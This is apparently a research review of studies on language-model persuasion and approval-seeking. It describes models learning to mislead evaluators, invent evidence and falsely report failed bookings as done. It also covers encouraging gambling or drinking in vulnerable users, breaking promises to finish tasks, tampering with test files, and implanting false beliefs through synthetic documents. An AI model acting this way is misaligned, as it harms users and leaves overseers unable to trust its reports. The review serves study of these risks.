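The experiment shows that giving the model information about a participant in advance adds little to its persuasiveness in conversation. It doesn't measure how much the model adapts as the conversation goes on, because even without a profile, the model could read everything the participant wrote. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed 200-word message. Some of that advantage may have come from answering the participant's objections, though a conversation also leaves room for more facts.

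*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

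The researchers then coached the debaters and, in a separate condition, limited the AI to messages of roughly human length and speed. Against the coached debaters, the unrestricted AI still led by 4.1 points, but the restricted AI had no lead. The restriction also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of its arguments' strength fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. If the AI's advantage had come mainly from reading people better, some of it should have remained when its messages were short.

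Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the number of claims might matter, but the data don't show which is right. A long list may simply make a case look strong, or each claim may add a little to the effect. More claims may also give each person a better chance of seeing the one that persuades her. In that case, a model that can make 37 claims has less need to predict which one that will be.

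*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with human persuaders. People did better than o3 in a controlled task where the persuader didn't know the target's state of mind. In more realistic experiments with human targets, o3 was at least as persuasive as people. It disclosed more information than the human persuaders and appealed less to the targets' mental states. A model can apparently be persuasive without being good at the planning around a listener's state of mind that the controlled task requires.

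Some studies do find that tailoring works. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites four experiments by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised messages from ChatGPT were significantly more influential than general ones. A profile may help more with a single message, because the writer can't learn about the reader through conversation. The same paper cites a study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81.2 per cent higher odds of persuading someone than a human without such information. Both the persuader and the information differed, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of tailoring.

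A model that successfully adapts to readers' preferences may still not change their behavior. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy, but had no consistent effect on their donations to charity. A model that learned to predict ratings could therefore be poor at predicting its text's other effects on readers.

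### Matching an explanation to the reader's education

*ELI-Why* (2025) tested whether language models could explain the same thing to people with elementary school, high school or graduate-level education. In one of its two human studies, raters acting as educators judged which of these backgrounds each explanation suited. GPT-4's explanations matched the intended background 50 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for explanations that laypeople had put together.

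If each explanation suited exactly one of three equally common levels, random guessing would match about a third of the time, so GPT-4 was probably adapting somewhat, though not very well. Newer models may do better. The raters were judging on behalf of other readers, so the 50 per cent figure does not measure whether a child or a graduate student understood the explanations.

A model could adapt this much by associating "elementary school" with short words and "graduate" with technical terms. To predict a child's reaction, it would need to anticipate where the child will get lost, perhaps at a short word like "charge" that she knows only from shops and phones. A model that only replaced long words with short ones would leave "charge" in.

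Comparing a model's forecasts with its answers would be a stricter test, but it has a similar weakness. Suppose a model predicts, when asked, that a retired drill sergeant will enjoy harsh criticism of his first poem, and it also writes him harsh comments, but he is actually terrified of showing the poem to anyone. The model might have used its forecast to write the comments, or the words "drill sergeant" might have separately led to both the forecast and the harsh tone. Researchers can't easily distinguish these two explanations with experiments that change only the text.

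## Experiments that train models on simulated or real approval

Researchers who train a model themselves can choose whose approval earns a reward and observe how the model's outputs change. If the outputs also win approval from people who took no part in the training, the model may have learned something about how people react. But selection could produce the same result. Training makes outputs that please the grader more common, and if those outputs also happen to fool people, the model will fool people more often without predicting anyone's reaction.

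### Errors that people fail to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. They needed tasks with known answers, so they used a reading test and a programming test. In the reading test, the model picked one of two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming test, it wrote a Python program. Each problem had an average of about 34 unit tests, each of which ran the program on one input and checked the output, and the program counted as correct only if it passed them all. The models, built on Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, had 7 billion parameters each and are now quite old.

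For the reading test, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they used an automatic reward of 1 if the model's code passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, people who checked programs had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The automatic reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

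After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
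| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column is the false-positive rate, calculated on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

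In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and evaluators' errors by 14.4. If correctness stayed level, practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, errors rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0, so on the same assumption evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers. These inferences are rough because correctness did shift slightly. But a model that predicted what would convince its evaluators should also have been able to defend its correct answers better.

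The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not simply put in less effort.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a better reward, given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the original rewards. So reinforcement learning doesn't make errors convincing by itself, and flaws in the original rewards were probably responsible for the larger increase. The reading-comprehension result is harder to interpret, because the better reward didn't depend on the model's arguments. These were so unconvincing that evaluators often chose "not sure", which the researchers counted as disagreeing with the model.

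### Whether convincing errors need a model of the evaluator

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests that evaluators write. Selection is a simpler explanation. Suppose evaluators accept 60 per cent of wrong programs that pass the simplest tests and 10 per cent of those that don't. If 40 per cent of a model's wrong programs pass the simplest tests, evaluators will accept 30 per cent of its wrong programs. If training raises that 40 per cent to 76 per cent, they will accept 48 per cent. I made up the inputs, but the results nearly match the observed rates, and the example works even if the model has no representation of evaluators.

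The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but its layout was so clear that evaluators could easily find the mistake. The reward depended only on two tests, and neat code that passed them earned just as much, so the reward gave the model no incentive to confuse people, even though the tangled code looks like a trick to do so.

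A model of the evaluator is more likely to appear in the reading test, because its reward models had learned from human judgements and scored the arguments themselves. To defend one answer about open-access publishing, the trained model invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The model had made up evidence before RLHF too, but less convincingly. Inventing suitable evidence for a new question takes more flexibility than repeating a stock phrase, but it could come from a general habit of backing answers with figures and quotations. The model also had no information about who would judge a particular answer, so at most it could have learned what convinces evaluators on average.

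A model that knowingly misled people might show some internal sign that it considered its own program wrong. Wen and colleagues looked for such a sign with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. This is only weak evidence that the RLHF model wasn't knowingly deceptive, because a different probe might have worked.

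*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes these results. After reviewing the study's code, they argue that major bugs may explain much of the evidence, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In a version posted on LessWrong, they add that they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

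Wen and colleagues took the rise in correctness under the better reward as a sign that their training worked properly. But training can pass that check and still make the other rewards too easy to exploit. Unless someone repeats the remaining experiments with corrected code, the study is poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes errors more convincing. It is better evidence of what can happen to human evaluators once a model learns to exploit a flawed reward.

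### Finding the few users who reward encouragement

Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier co-led a study in which the model did get information about individual users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on ratings from the users they were talking to. The users were simulated. In most of the experiments, one copy of Llama 3 8B played the users and another was the assistant being trained.

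The simulated user rated each of the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. Training treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. It then made the assistant more likely to write messages like those in the top group and less likely to write ones like those in the bottom group, and repeated the process over several rounds.

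In one set of conversations, the assistant tried to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned an error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking. It didn't need to distinguish between users to use either tactic.

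The therapy conversations did require this in some experiments. Users described a harmful urge, such as gambling or drinking, and only some of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. The assistant also saw a short profile of each user, which might suggest that the therapist could easily convince a vulnerable user or that another user made her own decisions.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority of other users. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between it and the original model.

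Telling such a small group of users apart added very little reward in the earlier toy calculation, but the group could have this effect here because this training method learns only from the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations. The algorithm, as written in the paper, ranks all of a round's conversations together and keeps the top 6.25 per cent as positive examples. If vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of those examples (2 ÷ 6.25 = 0.32).

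The study is strong evidence that training on approval can make a model treat readers differently. In one comparison, the same trained model gave different answers to two users whose profiles and messages were almost identical except for their character traits. This rules out a habit of encouraging everyone, but a habit of encouraging anyone whose profile mentions gullibility could explain the result.

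The researchers' follow-up experiments, in which half of the users were vulnerable, make the habit account more plausible. In one version, the users' profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The assistant learned to encourage the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users.

General knowledge of people gives a model no reason to expect that someone who likes red will welcome encouragement to gamble. The assistant must have learned the connection from the ratings, and a simple association between red and encouragement would have been enough. If training had mainly drawn on what the model already knew about gullible people, gullibility should have been an easier cue to learn than a liking for red. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible made the model more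 careful with that user, so it was slower to learn that encouragement earned reward.

In another version, both groups began with identical information, and the assistant could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. This is closer to the reader account because the assistant adjusted to what the user wrote. But it could have done that by continuing whatever the user seemed to like, without predicting the next reaction.

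At those rates, the model would get very little reward if vulnerable users were rare. If 20 of 1,000 users were vulnerable, the assistant would behave harmfully towards 15 of them and 196 of the others. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the share of vulnerable users.

A better test of whether the assistant predicts reactions would use someone who likes red but has just written that encouragement makes her feel worse. If it does, it should stop encouraging her, whereas an assistant that has only learned to associate red with encouragement should continue.

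The researchers gave a trained assistant a hidden scratchpad where it could reason before replying, though it hadn't used one in training. In some cases, its reasoning gave the correct explanation for treating vulnerable users differently, which suggests that it was responding to more than a simple cue. But almost all of its reasoning justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's description. The reasoning may have been an excuse for replies that training had already made likely, and the researchers are cautious about drawing conclusions from the scratchpad.

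### Training on what an audience thinks

Williams and colleagues' assistant learned from ratings alone, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also trained models to predict the audience's written thoughts. Their models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For example, a model wrote two pitches for each product, reasoning before each one. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different life stories, who each wrote down their thoughts about the two pitches and chose one.

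El and Zou compared two ways of training on these responses. Rejection finetuning keeps the pitch that the majority preferred, discards the other, and trains the model to imitate the preferred pitch and the reasoning that led to it. The text-feedback method does the same but adds a term to the loss:

L(text feedback) = L(rejection finetuning) − λ · Σᵢ ln π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

In this formula, a is the product, m₁ and m₂ are the two pitches, and tᵢ is what audience member i wrote about them. π is the probability that the model gives to those words, and the sum runs over all 20 members. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting their thoughts. The constant λ, which El and Zou set to 1, is the weight of this task. The formula leaves out the average over training examples.

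This puts readers' reactions into the loss, which ordinary chat training leaves out. But the formula doesn't include the life story of the person whose thoughts the model predicts, so the model can learn which reactions a pitch tends to get across the audience, but not who will have which reaction. It also predicts thoughts about finished pitches and, unlike Zeng and colleagues' assistant, has no step in which it predicts a reaction and revises its draft. Any benefit has to come from changes to the network that both tasks share.

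In the table, a gain is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model to the original, minus 50 percentage points. The last three columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for elections and social media).

| Task and model | Gain with rejection finetuning | Gain with text feedback | Flagged before training | Flagged after rejection finetuning | Flagged after text feedback |
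|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.08 | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +6.26 | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.41 | +3.04 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.16 | +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +5.44 | +7.51 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.82 | +2.43 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

When the two kinds of trained model competed directly, the text-feedback version won more often in four of the six cases. Learning to predict the audience's thoughts seems to help a little. This may be because it teaches the model to anticipate reactions, or because the thoughts show what makes a pitch effective, as a writing teacher's comments would. El and Zou also warn that the model may have picked up stylistic cues, which a simulated audience may favour because they match its own style. Training another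 copy on thoughts from a different simulated audience would help separate these explanations.

Misleading content usually increased with success, but the two were only loosely related. Qwen's sales pitches hardly won more often after rejection finetuning, yet the flagged share rose by 57 per cent, from about 9 pitches to about 15 across 1,024 products. Llama's social media posts won more often after training while containing less disinformation. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection finetuning and the second from text feedback.

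Some of the paper's examples also suggest more about the audience than others. After text-feedback training, a model's ad described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A buyer might well like that detail. In another example, a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, while the news article said at least 78. Readers seem unlikely to prefer a post because of two extra deaths, so this looks more like an ordinary mistake.

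El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by demographic details such as age, education and income. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns still increased. Election disinformation had risen by 25 per cent on average with the first audience, but did not change on average with the second. The models may therefore have adapted to each audience during training, though so few messages were flagged that some of the difference could be noise.

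In a further test, real people compared product descriptions from the original Llama model with descriptions from the version trained on text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to its 55.9 per cent win rate with the simulated audience. The model had no information about these participants but had learned something about sales writing that appeals to people in general, which a policy trained by selection alone could also learn.

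### Winning over an unfamiliar judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used language models as graders, which they call judges, with no real or simulated readers. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained policies to earn high scores from the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

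Policies trained with the judges that didn't reason eventually got nearly perfect scores from them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. When policies were trained with the reasoning judges, their scores from both those judges and gpt-oss-120b rose. But when the researchers read the answers from the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It had learned a way of writing that got high scores for useless answers, and it wrote this way consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected.

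The approach also worked with a judge that had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 compared the answers on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. This small model scored 89.6 per cent on the creative writing section, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 per cent, but only 39.1 per cent on the hard prompts section.

A user who asked for an essay would be unlikely to be pleased with an answer that didn't include one. A model that wrote with the user's reaction in mind would have had good reason to avoid these answers, so the reader account fits this policy badly. It is less clear whether the policy represented its judge. Its scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Selection would produce this pattern if the policy happened on a successful kind of answer and training made it common.

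Selection can also explain why the approach worked on gpt-oss-120b. The reasoning judges had first learned to imitate its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that step, policies got high scores only from the judge that trained them. Yet skipping it barely changed how closely the smaller of the two reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers (85.1 instead of 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Imitating the reasoning probably gave the small judges some of the large judge's weaknesses, which didn't show up on the fixed set. A policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses in a small judge would then also get high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

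The success with GPT-4.1 is harder to explain this way, because the small judges had never learned to imitate it. Many language models may share the weakness, or the policy may have learned something more general about what judges find convincing, which would be closer to the grader account. Policies based on two other models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so this kind of training doesn't reliably teach a model to win over unfamiliar judges.

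### Human, simulated and automated audiences

The four studies differ in who supplied the reward, who judged the trained model and what the model knew about its audience.

| Study | Source of the reward | Judges of the trained model | What the policy knew about its audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models trained on human judgements, or two unit tests | People | Nothing about the individual evaluator |
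| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated users and an automated judge | The user's traits, favourite colour or replies |
| El and Zou | 20 simulated people | Simulated people, and real people in one sales test | Nothing about the individual audience member |
| Liu and colleagues | A small judge model | Larger judge models | Only the user's request |

Human judgements affected training in only one of these studies, through the reward models for the reading test, and people had made those judgements earlier, about other answers. The two studies that tested their models on people gave the models no information about those people. The only study that gave its model information about individuals used simulated users, whose preferences the researchers had chosen.

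The evidence about real people therefore concerns what wins approval on average. Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training usually has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. When users rate their own conversations, however, the model can have information about individual raters, as it would if a chat product stored memories about its users and trained on their thumbs-up ratings. None of these four experiments tested that combination of memories and user ratings.

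## Experiments that change what the model believes its grader wants

Training a model on a new source of approval changes the rewards, so the model's behaviour can change whether or not it represents that source. A better test of the grader account is to change only the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards, without rewarding any new behaviour.

A model that serves the user and a model that pleases the grader act alike while the user and the grader want the same thing, so ordinary good behaviour can't show which kind a model is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a game-playing agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could tell the two strategies apart until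 someone moved the coin. Once a model has been trained, researchers can't change what its grader rewarded, but they can still change what the model believes its grader wants.

### Teaching beliefs with invented documents

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented facts about the biases of reward models, meaning features that reward models supposedly score highly whether or not they improve an answer. The model exploited some biases that it had never been trained to exploit, which is hard to explain as a habit built up by rewards. The behaviour must have come from the description of what reward models prefer.

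But the researchers had deliberately trained this model to exploit other biases, so the result shows that a model can act on beliefs about its grader but doesn't show that ordinary training makes it do so. The model might also have taken the reward models' preferences as a sign of what users like.

Researchers implant such beliefs with a technique called synthetic document finetuning. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, using false claims such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The researchers first write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model then plans, writes and revises thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then finetune the target model to predict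 the text of these documents, as in pretraining. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 invented documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, and they usually trained Llama 3.3 70B.

"Belief" here means that the model acts as if the claim were true, and doesn't only repeat it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. They also told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. In addition, they had another model argue with it over four turns. The implanted beliefs mostly survived. Beliefs that came from a convincing prompt also carried over to related tasks, but the model often gave them up when challenged.

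Beliefs that contradict basic knowledge were much weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Claims about a grader's tastes should be easier to implant, because a model has little firm knowledge that contradicts them.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

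In a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues used this technique to measure reward-seeking, which they defined as behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader. They started with three choices of coding style that don't affect whether a program works. One was between building a Python list in a single line, called a list comprehension, and adding items one at a time in a for-loop. The others were between single and double quotation marks, and between catching errors and letting the program stop.

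The obvious experiment is to teach a model that its grader rewards comprehensions and see whether it writes more of them. If it does, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too and be trying to please users. Højmark and colleagues call this second possibility belief transfer, and it ruined their first experiments.

In one case, researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about an invented European regulation that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want its code to comply with European law, and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please other parties behaved similarly. Their behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from the shift whom a model was trying to please.

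The researchers gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. They trained two copies of a model, with the preferences reversed for the second copy, and compared how often each copy wrote comprehensions.

| What the model follows | Copy 1: grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Copy 2: grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | More comprehensions | Fewer comprehensions |
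| Users | Fewer comprehensions | More comprehensions |
| A fixed habit | No difference | No difference |

Both copies read about both styles, so exposure to the word "comprehension" alone can't produce a difference between them. The documents describe only what each party prefers. If they had described AI models writing comprehensions, the model could have imitated those models.

Højmark and colleagues compared four parties: an automated grader that OpenAI supposedly used to score code during training, developers worldwide who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and European law. European law served as a control because a model should rarely consider it while coding. Each party had about 4,600 documents for each preference, matched for length, so each copy of a model trained on about 9,200 documents.

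For a feature f, such as comprehensions, the measure is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit p = ln( p / (1 − p) )

R(G_f, D_¬f) is the rate of f in the copy trained to believe that the grader, G, prefers f and the other party, D, prefers its opposite, ¬f. R(G_¬f, D_f) is the rate of f in the copy trained to believe the reverse. A positive Δ_f means the model's behavior follows the grader's preference rather than D's.

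The formula uses log-odds because differences between percentages can mislead near 0 and 100. A rise from 50 to 59 per cent multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while a rise from 90 to 99 per cent, also nine points, multiplies them by 11. To avoid infinite values when a feature appears in every output or in none, the researchers calculate each rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of outputs with the feature and n is the total number of outputs.

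### Keeping a promise when the grader rewards honesty

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to complete some code with a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. It could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

One copy of the model learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers did this with an early and a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

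| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The last column comes from putting the rates into the formula. For the late checkpoint, ln(0.87/0.13) is 1.901 and ln(0.09/0.91) is −2.314, a difference of about 4.2. For the early checkpoint, the values are −0.405 and −1.153, a difference of about 0.75. So believing that the grader rewards finishing made the odds of a broken promise about 68 times as high at the late checkpoint, but only about twice as high at the early one.

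The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards finishing therefore changed its behaviour very little, and nearly all of the gap between the two copies arose because the other copy became much more honest. This would make sense if the late checkpoint already acted as though finishing earned reward.

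A strong habit of finishing tasks would also explain the high starting rate, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between the two copies of the late checkpoint. One copy had read that OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and it went on breaking its promise. The other had read that the grader valued honesty, and it mostly stopped. So the model's behaviour depended on whose preference it was, as the grader account predicts.

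The documents described situations much like the test, in which a constraint blocks a task and an agent must either secretly violate the constraint or admit failure. That similarity probably made the beliefs easier to apply, and a test less like the documents might produce a smaller gap. The similarity alone can't explain the difference between the checkpoints, since both had the same documents. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, also produced a large gap at the late checkpoint and a small one at the early checkpoint.

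### Growth over a training run

For the coding styles, Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from the same run on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law grew from the first checkpoint to the last. The estimated probability of an increase, given the sampling noise, rounded to 1.000 in all three cases. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, although users probably gained some influence relative to European law (probability 0.98).

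The growth was clear on short Python problems, but on coding problems that also posed an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank (the probability that it grew was 0.17). On a set of realistic programming exercises, the evidence for growth was weak against all three opponents. Ten of the 14 task sets combined coding with a conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor. The researchers had added these sets because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. The average is therefore weaker evidence about routine programming than the number of task sets suggests.

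A later checkpoint might also score higher because it recalls the documents more readily. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, but later ones mentioned the implanted beliefs more often while coding. On the ten added sets of tasks, the share of the longest pieces of reasoning that mentioned these beliefs rose from about 1 to 11 per cent.

Højmark and colleagues checked whether this explained the growth by repeating the analysis using only outputs whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly. The gap still grew on average, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. But the check is fairly weak, because this filter left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's outputs on each of the added sets, and none on several.

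These gaps are also hard to interpret because the models may not have been weighing the grader's preferences against the developers'. The experiment sets up a choice between the two, but the models' reasoning during the four main sets of tasks almost never mentioned anyone's preferences except the grader's. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that graders favoured single quotation marks and used them, without mentioning that the leadership wanted double ones. The study's definition still counts such behaviour as reward-seeking, but it is different from knowingly going against the developers' wishes.

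Coding tasks may bring graders to mind more readily than they do users or executives. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but they had not yet run that test. They note that the gap also grew on tasks less like ordinary software engineering, though all of those still involved writing code.

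### Testing the method on known cases

To test the measure, Højmark and colleagues finetuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to favour the grader, one to favour users and one to favour leadership. They first gave the original model tasks in which the three parties wanted different things, and told it which one to favour. They kept the attempts that did so, rewrote the reasoning to remove any trace of the instruction, and finetuned each copy on the attempts that favoured its party.

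On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party for all three models. For example, the model trained to please graders favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points on comprehensions. On the other three sets of tasks, the measure again identified the right party for the model trained to please graders and the one trained to please leadership, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

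Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the model rather than the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training moved the result towards users on all four sets of tasks. They also think this model learned its loyalty less well than the other two. When asked whom it served, it named users 82 per cent of the time, while the others named the parties they were trained to serve 99 and 94 per cent of the time.

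The user-pleasing model's actions don't support that last explanation, however. On new tasks like those used in training, it did what users wanted 72 per cent of the time, while the other two models favoured their own parties 67 and 70 per cent of the time. With only 54 attempts per model, these differences mean little, but the figures give no sign that the user-pleasing model was weaker in practice. The measure may be somewhat biased towards the grader. If so, comparing two versions of one model is safer than interpreting a single gap, because the bias should affect both versions.

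A second test used models that cheat to earn reward. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, such as by editing the tests a program is supposed to pass. It describes what a model does, while reward-seeking describes what the model's behaviour depends on, and a model can do either without the other. For example, a model might skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeking model might behave well as long as it believes its grader rewards good behaviour.

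Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both had learned to alter the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their measure to these models before and after that training. The table shows how far each model's rate of using comprehensions shifted towards the grader's preference on short Python problems, averaged over the three opposing parties.

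| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

A habit of tampering with tests does not explain why a model would write comprehensions when it learns that graders like them, and the documents never mentioned tampering. Training that rewarded one way of satisfying a grader therefore seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to whatever else it believed a grader wanted. Redwood had independently judged that this model learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about reward more openly, which fits the larger increase.

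The rise from 33 to 86 points is for only one style choice on one set of tasks. Results for the other styles and tasks mostly went the same way, except for Kimi K2.5 on the promise-keeping task. Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote code to catch errors on that task, whichever party favoured doing so, which made its average gap very uncertain.

### What the documents change besides beliefs

The method assumes that finetuning on documents changes the intended beliefs and leaves the rest of the model alone. The study's own checks suggest that this is only partly true, because the finetuning also weakened some of the tendencies that the researchers wanted to measure. The three models with known loyalties favoured their chosen parties 67 to 72 per cent of the time before finetuning and 37 to 46 per cent afterwards, though still more often than they favoured anyone else. After finetuning, the gpt-oss-120b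 reward hacker edited test files no more often than the ordinary version did (2 per cent of attempts for both), although it still found other ways to pass an impossible test.

Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report other side effects. After finetuning, gpt-oss-120b failed to stop at the end of its answer and continued into nonsense in roughly 2 to 10 per cent of outputs. Some finetuned models also did worse on general benchmarks. The synthetic documents can also become repetitive, and at one point the name "Sarah Chen" appeared in them 439,000 times.

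The main practical problem was that models often recalled a belief when asked about it but did not use it in a task. Slocum and colleagues had mixed web pages in with the invented documents and put a special tag before each invented document, to stop models from mentioning the implanted claim when it was irrelevant. Højmark and colleagues left out both because they wanted models to bring up the belief. Even so, models rarely recalled it during some tasks. A small gap could therefore mean that a model doesn't follow its grader, or just that it didn't recall the belief during the task.

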